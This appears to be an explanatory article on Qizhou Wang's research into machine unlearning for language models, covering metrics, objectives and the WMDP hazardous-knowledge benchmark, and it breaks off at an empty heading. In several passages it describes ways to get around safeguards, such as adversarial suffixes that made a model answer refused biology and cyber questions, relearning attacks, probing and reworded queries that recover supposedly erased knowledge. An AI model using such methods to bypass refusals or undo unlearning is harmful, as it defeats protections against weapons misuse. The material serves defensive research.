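# Qizhou Wang's work on machine unlearning and the removal of hazardous knowledge from language models

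## What removing hazardous knowledge means, and what Qizhou Wang has worked on

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen part of what it has learned and keeps the rest. Interest in it grew out of privacy law, because people who can make a company delete their records may also want those records removed from any model that learned from them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, widened the problem. Training adjusts a language model's billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Most of that text comes from the web, so the weights end up encoding private details, copyrighted prose and some of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Retraining a large model without the unwanted text costs too much to do on request, so researchers try to edit the existing weights.

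Qizhou Wang is a postdoctoral researcher at RIKEN AIP, an AI research centre in Tokyo. Wang has studied how to measure whether unlearning succeeded and which training objectives (the quantities that training increases or decreases) make it succeed.

An unlearning run normally uses two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose. The retain set contains other material, on which the model should go on behaving as before. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, name the two matching goals removal and retention. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, write them as a pair of inequalities. Let $R(D;\theta)$ be the error of a model with weights $\theta$ on data $D$; by default they use the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the text,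 so a higher value means that the model predicts it worse. With $\theta_o$ for the original weights, $\theta_u$ for the weights after unlearning, $D_t$ for the whole training data and $D_u$ for the part to forget, the goals are:

- Removal: $R(D_u;\theta_u) \gg R(D_u;\theta_o)$
- Retention: $R(D_t \setminus D_u;\theta_u) \le R(D_t \setminus D_u;\theta_o)$

Nobody can check the second line in full, because it covers everything else in the model's training data. Wang's experiments check it on 400 question-and-answer pairs excluded from the unlearning run. The first line requires the error to rise a lot but sets no stopping point.

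### Full removal and influence removal

Unlearning has two accepted goals. Influence removal, the older one, aims for a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the forget set, and uses a second model retrained from scratch without those data as the reference. Full removal aims to erase the knowledge as far as possible, regardless of what the retrained model would know. Wang and colleagues adopt full removal in the objectives paper because they consider it more practical and simpler to analyse.

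If a developer deletes every paper on viral reverse genetics (methods for reconstructing viruses) from the training data and trains a new model, that model will still have learned from textbooks, lecture notes and papers in neighbouring fields, and it may be able to piece together part of what the deleted papers contained. This retrained model is the ideal under the standard of influence removal, so an unlearned model succeeds if it matches it. That standard suits a privacy claim, where the complaint is about the use of one person's data, but it is too weak for safety, because an attacker can use the model's explanation of the method whichever documents it came from. Safety requires full removal, which probably does more damage to knowledge the model is supposed to keep, because the leftover knowledge rests on ordinary biology.

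Wang and colleagues report that the two goals generally agree in their experiments, but one would expect this because they use TOFU, a benchmark built on invented authors. GPT-4 wrote the authors' profiles, each with 20 questions and answers. The experimenter first trains a model on these and then makes it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Since the authors exist nowhere else, a model that never saw the profiles knows nothing about them, so acting as if it had never seen the data is nearly the same as having the knowledge erased, whereas knowledge of virology can't be separated so cleanly from the rest of what a model learns.

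Even on TOFU, unlearning can remove answers from a model without making it resemble one that never had them. With the Llama-2-7B model and 5% of the data to forget, one of the objectives that Wang and colleagues propose cut extraction strength, a score for how much of an answer the model can complete word for word, from 0.77 to 0.02 on the forget set. But the statistical test that compares the model with one trained without the data gave the same very poor result as before unlearning. Wang and colleagues leave open which of these two goals suits language models better, though for hazardous knowledge, removing the answers seems the clear choice.

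### WMDP, the stand-in for dangerous knowledge

The usual test for removal of hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues released in March 2024 in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The table shows the make-up of the set and the scores Li and colleagues measured for three models of the time, before any unlearning.

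| Domain | Questions | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 63.7% | 75.3% | 82.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 44.0% | 49.7% | 55.3% |
| Chemistry | 408 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 64.7% |

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from threat models, which describe step by step how an attacker would proceed. For biology, the steps are choosing an agent, designing, building and testing it, and releasing it. For cybersecurity, they range from scouting a target to keeping control of a machine after the break-in. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

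WMDP's questions are a proxy because a public list of truly dangerous questions would help attackers. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels: general science that a model should keep, the dangerous knowledge itself, and a band between them. WMDP's questions cover this band, which includes knowledge that leads up to the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. The hope is that a model that loses the band will also lose much of the dangerous knowledge. For instance, someone who knows nothing of published research on making pathogens more transmissible would struggle to design a new pathogen.

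Li and colleagues could test this assumption to a small extent. While building the set, they had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and they kept these as a private test. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that performance on the public questions tracks performance on slightly more dangerous questions of the same form. But it covers only one model and one domain, and it doesn't show whether a model would help someone working in a laboratory. Li and colleagues caution that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. They are more confident that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge, and later doubts about WMDP as a measure have focused on that inference.

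In TOFU, the forget set contains exactly the facts to remove, whereas in WMDP the questions are used only for testing and the method trains on other text. For biology, that text is the PubMed papers that the questions drew on. The rest is passages from GitHub that a language model had rated at least 9 out of 10 for offensive detail. These texts are only a sample of a subject, so the removal has to extend to the rest of it. Li and colleagues did not attempt removal for chemistry because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the damage to general ability.

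Researchers test retention separately, mostly with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects. A good result is a WMDP score near 25% with an MMLU score close to the original. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses WMDP's texts as the forget set and general Wikipedia text as the retain set, and reports accuracy on WMDP and MMLU.

### Why remove the knowledge at all

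Developers already have an easier safeguard, which is to train the model to refuse, but a model that refuses still has the knowledge. Li and colleagues took two questions that Yi-34B refused, one on biology and one on cybersecurity, and ran an automated search for a string of odd-looking text to append to each. The search took fewer than 50 steps to find strings that made the model comply. Such an attack can't extract knowledge that the model no longer has. This is the central argument for unlearning as a safety measure, and it holds only to the extent that the knowledge has been removed.

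Another option is to put a filter around the model. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) describes one such system (this Wang is Suhang Wang of Pennsylvania State University, not Qizhou Wang). It groups the forget set by topic and has a language model write one refusal rule for each group. When a query is close to one of the groups, a model reads the relevant rules and decides whether to refuse. With two base models, the system refused between 93% and 97% of WMDP questions in each domain and only about 3% of MMLU questions. It is also easy to audit and reverse, since withdrawing an unlearning request means deleting a rule.

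Pan and Wang call this unlearning, but it falls outside the definition used here because the weights never change. The difference may not matter much for a company that runs the model on its own servers. But anyone else who has a copy of the weights can run the model without the rules, with all its original knowledge intact.

So removal has its clearest advantage over filters when the weights are public, but that is also when it is hardest to make removal last, because anyone with the weights can train the model further to try to restore the knowledge. Li and colleagues made their case mainly for closed models. An attacker might use the provider's fine-tuning service to teach a closed model something harmful, and the provider can respond by running unlearning last, just before serving the model. They claim less for open models. Unlearning can make an open model safe as released, but it doesn't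 prevent relearning, which undid their own method when they tried it.

Li and colleagues give three replies to another objection, that attackers are held back by the difficulty of getting equipment and materials rather than by a lack of knowledge. First, laboratory automation and outsourcing may loosen these physical limits. Second, some hazardous knowledge is about how to get around the limits, such as weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders. Third, knowing about more harmful agents raises the expected harm even if the other obstacles remain. These arguments rest on plausibility, though the second is hard to dismiss.

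### The same knowledge serves defenders

The main objection in principle is that virologists, vaccine developers and security engineers need much of the knowledge that WMDP classifies as hazardous. For example, it has 228 questions on viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genetic material into cells, and gene therapy depends on them. Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical benefit but include the topic because they judge that the wider public gains little from the information. In the cybersecurity part, 298 questions are about dissecting network packets, which people who defend networks do every day. Li and colleagues say they favoured offensive knowledge when they chose questions, but offensive and defensive knowledge are hard to separate in cybersecurity, and they concede that unlearning there may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

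Li and colleagues' results show that RMU, the unlearning method they published with WMDP, also removed harmless knowledge. It lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but the model's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give, and its score on computer security fell from 65% to 45%. These questions are introductory and well short of hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues attribute the damage to imprecision, because the retain set was general Wikipedia text and didn't specify which virology to keep. Better retain sets might reduce the loss, but they would not settle the objection, since some of the knowledge has both harmful and legitimate uses.

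Their remedy is structured access, in which the developer serves the unlearned model to the public and the original model to approved users, such as virology researchers and security professionals, after checking who they are and what they intend. This is reasonable for virology, where most of the people with a serious need work at institutions that can vouch for them. It looks weaker for cybersecurity, where the defenders include volunteers and the staff of small firms, and the developer would have to vet many people. The original model must also stay on the developer's servers, because an approved user with a copy of the weights could pass it on.

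### Wang's papers and their purpose

Wang did a doctorate at Hong Kong Baptist University under Bo Han from 2021 to 2025, and joined Masashi Sugiyama's team at RIKEN AIP in 2026. Wang's earlier work aimed to make machine learning reliable by coping with wrongly labelled training data and detecting inputs unlike anything in the training set. Wang then turned to language models and was first author of two unlearning papers at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper on evaluation came out of an internship at RIKEN, and the one on objectives came out of a remote visit to Kilian Weinberger's group at Cornell.

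Both papers start from concerns other than weapons. The objectives paper opens with copyright and privacy, and mentions the misuse of models for illegal activities only in part of one sentence, which cites WMDP. The evaluation paper lists copyright, fairness and toxicity among its reasons, and its ethics statement refers to private and harmful information in general terms. Wang and colleagues ran every experiment in the objectives paper, and the main experiments in the evaluation paper, on TOFU, a benchmark for removing facts about fictional authors, using Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B. Both papers include RMU, which was designed to remove weapons knowledge, among the methods they compare on this task.

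Wang has since worked on unlearning mostly as a co-author. *GRU* (ICML 2025) deals with the trade-off between unlearning and retention. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* and *Explainable LLM Unlearning through Reasoning* both appeared at ICLR 2026, and ICML 2026 accepted two more unlearning papers. Wang is now also interested in preference optimisation (training a model on judgements of which answers are better) and memory for AI agents.

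## How to measure whether knowledge has been removed

When a model loses knowledge, its error on the forget set rises. But the error can also rise when the model still has the knowledge and only stops stating it when asked in the usual way. An evaluation that doesn't distinguish the two cases will overrate unlearning. In their evaluation paper, Wang and colleagues look for a score that measures the knowledge left in the weights, and then for a fair way to compare a model that forgets more with one that retains more.

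### Choosing the metric

Wang and colleagues start from five existing scores. Each works on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes one at a time.

- Perplexity rises as the model assigns the correct answer a lower probability.
- ROUGE-L finds the longest run of words, in order but with gaps allowed, that the model's answer shares with the correct one.
- Exact memorization is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when it has all the correct tokens before each one.
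- Extraction strength (ES) is the share of the answer that the model completes exactly after the shortest sufficient opening.
- KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model.

For a question $x$ with a correct answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, ES is

$$\mathrm{ES}(x,y;\theta)=1-\frac{1}{|y|}\min\{k : f([x,y_{\le k}];\theta)=y_{>k}\}$$

Here $y_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the answer, $y_{>k}$ is the rest, and $f$ is the model's continuation when it takes the most probable token at every step. Suppose the answer has ten tokens. Before unlearning, the model must be given the first two to complete the other eight, so $k=2$ and ES is 0.8. After unlearning, it must be given nine, so ES is 0.1. If it can't produce even the last token, ES is 0. The score for a dataset is the average over its answers, and it should be low on the forget set and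 high on other data.

Here $k$ is the position of the last token the model gets wrong when given the correct preceding tokens. A model that gets the first nine tokens of a ten-token answer right and misses the last therefore scores 0.9 on exact memorization and 0 on ES. This hardly matters for an invented author's birth date, but a hazardous answer may have its important word near the beginning and a harmless one at the end, so a model could score 0 on ES and still predict the important word.

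To choose among the five scores, Wang and colleagues subjected unlearned models to four attacks:

- Jailbreak prompts: one tells the model to answer without apologising, and another has it begin by announcing that it knows the answer.
- Probing: a simple linear map, trained for the purpose, tries to read the answer from the model's middle layers.
- Relearning: the model trains on the forget set again for one pass.
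- Token noise: random tokens replace 5% of the correct answer, and the score uses this corrupted answer as its target.

Wang and colleagues asked that the scores before and after an attack lie close to a straight line, as measured by the Pearson correlation, since it would be unrealistic to expect a score to stay the same. They compared scores across two models (Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B), three forget-set sizes (1%, 5% and 10% of TOFU) and four unlearning methods, to reduce the influence of any one method's quirks.

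Relearning affected the scores most, and ROUGE-L was the least robust to it. ES was the most robust under both relearning and probing, while the perplexity scores on data outside the forget set even correlated negatively under probing. Jailbreaks and token noise affected the scores less, and ES and perplexity performed similarly under them. Wang and colleagues therefore adopted ES to measure both removal and retention.

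### Comparing models at equal retention

Even a perfect metric gives two scores per model, one for the data to be forgotten (the forget set) and one for other data. When Llama-2-7B has to forget 5% of the data, gradient ascent (GA), which lowers the probability of the forget set's text, reduces extraction strength (ES) to zero on both. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the forget set as dispreferred answers, results in an ES of 0.09 on the forget set and 0.50 on other data. Neither method is plainly better, because GA removes more of the forget set but NPO retains more of the other data.

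Wang and colleagues' solution, unlearning with control (UWC), first brings every model back to similar retention and then compares removal alone. It does this by mixing the old and new weights:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_o+\alpha\,\theta_u$$

At $\alpha=0$ the mixture is the original model, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the unlearned one. The procedure takes the largest $\alpha$ at which the mixture still keeps a set share of the original ES on other data, 95% for Phi-1.5 and 90% for Llama-2-7B. ES changes smoothly with $\alpha$ and almost always in one direction, so a binary search finds this $\alpha$ quickly. Equalizing retention by adjusting each method's training settings is harder, because Wang and colleagues found that small adjustments changed the results abruptly, and each attempt requires another training run.

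The table gives ES for Llama-2-7B at 5% forgetting. "GA with KL" adds a term to GA that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones.

| Model | Other data, before mixing | Forget set, before mixing | Other data, after mixing | Forget set, after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8277 | 0.7735 | n/a | n/a |
| GA | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.7780 | 0.7033 |
| GA with KL | 0.1985 | 0.0000 | 0.7207 | 0.0953 |
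| NPO | 0.4991 | 0.0891 | 0.7207 | 0.1104 |
| RMU | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.7112 | 0.4034 |

GA's apparent success disappears almost entirely once the model has to remain usable. NPO and GA with KL do far better, and they can be compared fairly because they end at identical retention. They are nearly level here, but NPO leaves more knowledge in the model than GA with KL at 1% forgetting (0.25 against 0.05) and at 10% (0.37 against 0.28).

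The match in retention is only rough for the other two. The threshold was 0.745, which is 90% of 0.8277. GA stayed above it and the other three fell below it, so the table is somewhat unfair to GA. The choice of threshold also affects the ranking. In Wang and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B, GA leaves less knowledge of the forget set than NPO at thresholds of 40% and 60%, but more at 90%, although they report that the ranking of methods is the same at every threshold. At the two lower thresholds, NPO's mixtures also retained much more than GA's, so those comparisons aren't at equal retention either.

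Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that GA unlearns too much and NPO too little. During GA training, ES on the forget set soon reaches zero while the loss continues to change. By this measure, the later steps have nothing left to remove, but they continue to damage other knowledge. NPO's built-in weighting reduces an answer's influence on training as the answer becomes less likely. This weighting falls to nearly zero shortly after the first of five passes through the data, after which the loss and ES hardly change and some of the knowledge remains.

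A run of GA with KL that stopped after two passes supports the first diagnosis. After mixing, it scored 0.0231 on the forget set and 0.7928 on other data, both better than the full five-pass run.

### Limits for hazardous knowledge

UWC is a good way to choose between methods on TOFU. But a safety team needs to know whether a particular model still has the knowledge, and the test used to justify ES doesn't show this, because it measures how well scores before an attack correlate with scores after it. Suppose three models score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 before an attack and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 after it. The correlation is 1 and the ranking is unchanged, even though every model has recovered most of the answers. A safety team therefore needs to set a limit on the score after the attack.

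Wang and colleagues also assume that an attack changes a model's behaviour but not its knowledge, so a score that ranks models differently under attack must have been measuring behaviour. Relearning breaks this assumption, because training on the forget set restores knowledge. They acknowledge this and advise giving more weight to jailbreaks and probing. But ES clearly beat the other scores on only two attacks, relearning and probing. They trained the linear maps for probing on the whole of TOFU, including the answers to be forgotten, so some of what the probes recovered may have come from that training.

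A larger problem for safety is that ES measures only exact wording, and instructions for making a pathogen are just as useful when paraphrased. Wang and colleagues partly address this by also computing ES on TOFU's paraphrased versions. After calibration, RMU roughly halved ES on the original wording, from 0.77 to 0.40, but barely lowered it on the paraphrases, from 0.41 to 0.39. On the paraphrases, GA with KL lowered ES to 0.15 and NPO lowered it to 0.28.

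These paraphrases are still fixed strings that the model must reproduce exactly. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) cites work by Singh and colleagues in which models that seemed to have forgotten information revealed it when the questions were reworded. Singh and colleagues recommend judging answers by meaning and reporting the worst result over several wordings. For hazardous knowledge, the worst result is the right one to report, since an attacker can try as many wordings as they like. ES alone would miss spurious unlearning, where the model scores as having forgotten but still gives the knowledge in other words.

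Wang and colleagues also left multiple-choice accuracy out of their candidate metrics because it depends on hand-written questions for each task. WMDP uses multiple-choice accuracy, so their comparison offers no evidence for or against WMDP's choice of metric. ES can't simply replace it, because WMDP's forget set consists of papers and web text, and a model can understand a virology paper without being able to recite it. ES on such text would probably be close to zero before any unlearning, so unlearning could barely lower it.

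### Testing metrics on models with known histories

A metric can be tested more directly on models whose training is known. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) did this for 12 metrics in *OpenUnlearning*, using Llama-3.2-1B and the 10% TOFU forget set. They trained 30 models on the facts to be forgotten, some on questions and answers and others on biographies or paraphrases, and another 30 on similar data without those facts. A metric's faithfulness is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen model with the knowledge higher than a randomly chosen model without it.

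They also measured each metric's robustness on models drawn from about 400 that eight unlearning methods had produced. They excluded models that had lost over 20% of their general usefulness and models that did not count as unlearned under the metric being tested. In one test, they stored the remaining models' weights at 4-bit precision, which adds no knowledge and so should not raise the score. In the other, they trained the models on the forget set, which should raise the score no faster than it does for a model that never had the facts.

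ES scored highest overall at 0.85, followed by exact memorization at 0.80. ES scored 0.92 for faithfulness, 0.95 for robustness to lower precision and 0.68 for robustness to relearning. Truth ratio, which compares the probability of the right answer with that of a similar wrong one, was the most faithful at 0.95 but scored only 0.43 for robustness to relearning. The probability of a paraphrased answer scored 0.98 for robustness to relearning but 0.71 for faithfulness.

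This supports ES better than the original correlation test did, because Dorna and colleagues knew which models had learned the facts. They read their result as agreeing with Wang's. A low ES still does not prove that the facts are gone, since 0.68 means that models with a low ES often regained the facts faster than a model new to them would learn them. In the slides for their NeurIPS talk, Dorna and colleagues wrote that "no metric is truly faithful or robust". They also tried probing, but the probed models did so badly on every metric that no pattern emerged.

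Both studies used TOFU and small models, and the best metric seems to depend on the setting. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran the same kind of test with 13 metrics on a model that handles images as well as text. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, ranked first and ROUGE-L second, although ROUGE had done poorly in both text-only studies. Nobody has shown that ES would be the best metric for knowledge of virology or computer security.

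Dorna and colleagues' ranking of unlearning methods needs similar care because it combines removal with privacy and general usefulness, and its privacy scores are higher for models that resemble one retrained without the data. A variant of GA had the highest removal score, 0.97, but came last overall, partly because it had forgotten more than the retrained model. That penalty makes sense for influence removal, but forgetting more than the retrained model is the aim when the knowledge is hazardous, and the only objection is the damage to other abilities.

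### What a low WMDP score can mean

WMDP's creators were fairly confident that a model with a low score lacks the hazardous knowledge the benchmark tests. Researchers have recently questioned this inference because training on WMDP's forget texts can lower the score even on questions those texts don't cover.

Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, checked the overlap by searching the forget texts for the longer words in each correct answer. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Many of these matches are coincidences. Of the five cybersecurity matches they read, only one was real, a passage teaching a command much like the one in the question. In another, the question was about where to place a safeguard relative to a return address in memory, while the text mentioned the addresses of network cards.

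They estimate that the texts teach the answers to between 10% and 15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five examples are far too few to support this estimate, since one real match in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 70%. They didn't read any of the biology matches, where more of the overlap is probably real because WMDP's biology texts are the papers that the questions drew on. Even so, 46.1% is close to an upper limit for cybersecurity, not counting answers whose important words are short or that the texts phrase differently.

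Hu and colleagues use the mismatch to explain why their method, which targets specific passages, lowered cybersecurity accuracy by only three to five points while RMU achieves much larger drops. They argue that RMU disrupts reasoning about the whole domain, including questions the texts don't cover. That fits the drop RMU caused in MMLU scores on introductory virology. Hu and colleagues still consider WMDP a useful measure of ability in a hazardous domain, which is what needs measuring when the goal is full removal. But a low score can come from removing hazardous knowledge or from breaking the model's grasp of the entire subject.

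### Sorting unlearned models with TRIAGE

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, try to separate these cases by looking inside the model. They use three collections of text: the forget set, adjacent text from the same field that the model should keep, and generic text from Wikipedia. For each collection $C$ and each weight $\theta_i$ that unlearning can alter, they compute

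$$F_i(C;\theta)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

where $L$ is the model's error in predicting text $x$. A large $F_i$ means that a small change to the weight would strongly affect the error. Their main measure is the relative change in the whole set of these values:

$$\Delta(C)=\frac{\lVert F(C;\theta_o)-F(C;\theta_u)\rVert}{\lVert F(C;\theta_o)\rVert}$$

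TRIAGE then applies the rules below from top to bottom. The last column shows how TRIAGE classified 12 methods that Ataee and Triantafillou applied to Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP.

| Class | Rule | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| No-op | The shift is below 1.5% on all three collections | Three, none of them discussed here |
| Globally destructive | The generic shift exceeds 1% and is at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two | GA and three others |
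| Partially localized | The adjacent shift is smaller than the forget shift | RMU |
| Collateral dominant | The adjacent shift is at least as large as the forget shift | NPO and three others |

They set the 0.75 threshold after seeing the data. Across 65 pairs of method and model, no ratio fell between 0.66 and 0.85, so any threshold in that range would classify the models the same way.

The classes distinguish models that look alike on WMDP alone. GA and a variant of RMU cut accuracy on the WMDP questions by almost the same proportion, 55.1% and 53.9%, but GA's shift on generic text was 15.3%, compared with 0.5% for the variant. An ordinary MMLU score would also have revealed the problem with GA, so the comparison with adjacent text is the more distinctive contribution. Even RMU's shift was only slightly larger on the forget set (7.05%) than on adjacent text (6.04%), and the margins of error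 overlap.

It is unclear how much the adjacent shift matters in practice. Ataee and Triantafillou compared it with the loss of accuracy on MMLU's virology, college biology and computer security questions. Across the 12 methods, the gap between forget and adjacent shifts was almost uncorrelated with the corresponding gap in accuracy ($r=-0.13$). One method moved adjacent text by 17.8%, while accuracy on those questions dropped by only 6.6%. Ataee and Triantafillou leave open whether TRIAGE detects damage that multiple-choice questions miss or internal changes with no practical effect. They also warn that a large shift on the forget set doesn't prove removal, since a method may only have suppressed or rerouted the knowledge. They recommend using the classes to decide which models need further testing, including attempts at relearning.

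A method's class also depends on the model and the data. RMU is partially localized on the Llama models, collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B and a no-op on Qwen3-32B, so a developer can't assume that a result on one model will hold on another. On TOFU, most methods produced almost no shift on Llama and Zephyr. Ataee and Triantafillou suggest that removing facts learned in a brief round of extra training may need little internal change. If so, success on TOFU is weak evidence that a method can remove knowledge spread across a whole field.

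## How to choose the training objective

The training objective largely determines what else a model loses when it unlearns the forget set. Scores taken at the end of a run don't show which part of the objective caused the damage, so Wang and colleagues examine individual training steps with a quantity they call the gradient effect, or G-effect.

### What one training step does

The gradient of a quantity lists how steeply it rises as each weight increases. A training step moves the weights a short distance against the gradient of the unlearning objective $\mathcal{L}_u$. The G-effect compares that gradient with the gradient of the model's error $R$ on some data $D$:

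$$e=\nabla_\theta R(D;\theta)^\top\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_u(D_u;\theta)$$

For a small step of size $\eta$, the error on $D$ changes by about $-\eta e$, so the step improves the model's predictions on $D$ when the G-effect is positive and worsens them when it is negative. A good objective has a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and a G-effect of zero or more on other data.

Training can remove the targeted knowledge and preserve the rest at the same time if the gradients for the two kinds of data point in different directions. This is probably easier with facts about invented authors than with virology, which overlaps with ordinary biology.

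Wang and colleagues tracked the G-effect over about 60 steps of unlearning 5% of TOFU with Llama-2-7B. For the objectives they examined, the G-effect on other data stayed negative overall, so small losses in performance accumulated. They conclude that unlearning still needs a regularizer, an extra term computed on the retain set. Of the three regularizers they compared, they recommend the KL term used in GA with KL.

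### Gradient ascent and its weighted form

Gradient ascent (GA) lowers the log-probability of the forget set's text. For a token with probability $p$,

$$\nabla_\theta\log p=\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta p$$

The factor $1/p$ in GA's gradient is 1.1 for a token at $p=0.9$ and 100 for a token at $p=0.01$, about 90 times as large. GA therefore concentrates on tokens that the model has already nearly unlearned, and Wang and colleagues blame this factor for the damage GA causes. The ratio of 90 overstates the difference in the size of the updates, because $\nabla_\theta p$ shrinks as $p$ falls. Measured on the raw score that the model converts into a probability, the size of GA's gradient is $1-p$, which is 0.10 for the probable token and 0.99 for the improbable one. GA still pushes hardest on the tokens with the least left to remove, and it never stops, because $\log p$ has no lower limit.

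In the experiment, GA's G-effect on the forget set fell to about −350,000, and its G-effect on other data fell on a similar scale. The effect was largest in the shallow layers, near the model's input, where Wang and colleagues say general knowledge is stored.

Their remedy, weighted gradient ascent (WGA), multiplies each token's term by $p^\alpha$. If the weight counts as a constant within each step, the factor in front of $\nabla_\theta p$ becomes $p^{\alpha-1}$:

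| Token's probability | GA | WGA, $\alpha=1$ | WGA, $\alpha=7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.000000000001 |

Setting $\alpha=1$ cancels $1/p$ exactly. Wang and colleagues used $\alpha=7$ to unlearn 10% of TOFU, which almost stops training on any token with probability below 0.5. They say WGA works like early stopping.

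An $\alpha$ this high suits TOFU, because the experimenter has just trained the model to reproduce the answers, so most of their tokens start out highly probable. WMDP's biology texts are scientific papers, which contain many words that a model predicts with only moderate confidence. A large $\alpha$ would probably have little effect on many of those words.

### NPO and RMU

Negative preference optimization (NPO) also amounts to GA with a weight, but it gives one weight to the whole answer $s$:

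$$w=\frac{2\,p(s;\theta)^\beta}{p(s;\theta)^\beta+p(s;\theta_o)^\beta}$$

NPO's weight on an answer starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely than it was under the original parameters $\theta_o$. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes compound. If each token in a 20-token answer falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the whole answer becomes less than 1% as likely as before. With $\beta=0.5$, its weight drops to 0.15, even though each token is still the model's most likely output at that position. This helps to explain why NPO leaves knowledge in the model.

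Wang and colleagues also found that NPO tends to give more weight to answers whose removal does little harm elsewhere, but these answers contribute less to removal. Their token-wise version, TNPO, applies the formula to each token separately. In the example above, with the $\beta=5$ that they use for 10% forgetting, every token would still have a weight of 0.44.

Representation misdirection (RMU) works on activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. At each position in a hazardous text, it takes the activation $\phi$ at a chosen layer and trains the model to reduce

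$$\lVert\phi(s^{<i};\theta)-c\cdot u\rVert^2$$

where $s^{<i}$ is the text so far, $u$ is a fixed random vector and $c$ sets its length. The later layers then receive much the same meaningless signal whatever the text was about. A second term keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values. Wang and colleagues found RMU very sensitive to the choice of layer and of $c$; a bad value of $c$ can even work against unlearning.

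The table gives their extraction strength (ES) scores for Llama-2-7B at 10% forgetting, before any calibration for equal retention. Every method also used the KL term.

| Model | Other data (higher is better) | Forget set (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8277 | 0.8307 |
| GA | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| NPO | 0.1296 | 0.1388 |
| TNPO | 0.4531 | 0.0192 |
| WGA | 0.6642 | 0.0287 |
| RMU | 0.2580 | 0.0194 |

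WGA clearly performs best here. It removes nearly as much as RMU but keeps 80% of the original score on other data, compared with 31% for RMU. That is still below the 90% that Wang's calibration procedure requires for this model, and mixing some of the old weights back in to reach it would restore part of the forgotten material.

### Removing the part that does harm

Wang's next step was to correct the direction of each update, whatever the objective. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, compute two gradients at each step: $g_u$ for the unlearning objective and $g_r$ for the error on the retain set. Their dot product is the G-effect on the retain set. If it is negative, the method, gradient rectified unlearning (GRU), adds just enough of $g_r$ to bring it to zero:

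$$\tilde g_u=g_u+\frac{\max(-g_u\cdot g_r,\,0)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

If a model has two weights, with $g_u=(1,-3)$ and $g_r=(1,1)$, the dot product of the gradients is $-2$, so an ordinary step would raise the error on the retain set. Since $\lVert g_r\rVert^2=2$, GRU adds $g_r$ once and gets $(2,-2)$, whose dot product with $g_r$ is 0. The corrected step still makes 80% of the original step's progress on unlearning. If the two gradients pointed in opposite directions, the corrected step would be zero.

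The guarantee holds only for small steps and for what the retain set represents. GRU also estimates $g_r$ from small batches. Wang and colleagues tested GRU on WMDP with Zephyr-7B, which originally scored 58.1% on MMLU. Each cell below gives the score without GRU, then with it.

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 24.7% → 24.7% | 24.3% → 24.5% | 24.7% → 28.5% |
| WGA | 24.8% → 24.7% | 26.5% → 25.9% | 24.5% → 26.0% |
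| NPO | 26.6% → 25.6% | 27.9% → 27.9% | 30.3% → 37.0% |
| NPO with a retain loss | 27.1% → 26.4% | 34.9% → 35.2% | 47.2% → 50.3% |
| RMU | 26% → 26% | 31% → 28% | 41% → 44% |

GRU raised MMLU scores every time with little or no loss of removal, but the gains were modest. Adding GRU to NPO recovered seven points, compared with 17 from adding an ordinary retain loss, and the best result in the table is still eight points below the original model. WGA, which did best on TOFU, scored close to chance on MMLU with or without GRU.

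The comparison with RMU, in the paper's appendix, is hard to use. Wang and colleagues found the official code unstable, so they cut the weight on RMU's retention term from 1,200 to 100. RMU then scored only 41% on MMLU, whereas WMDP's creators had reported 57.1% for the same model. The result shows that GRU can help a badly tuned RMU, but it gives no reason to prefer the other methods to a well-tuned RMU.

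### Suppressing the answer and its paraphrases

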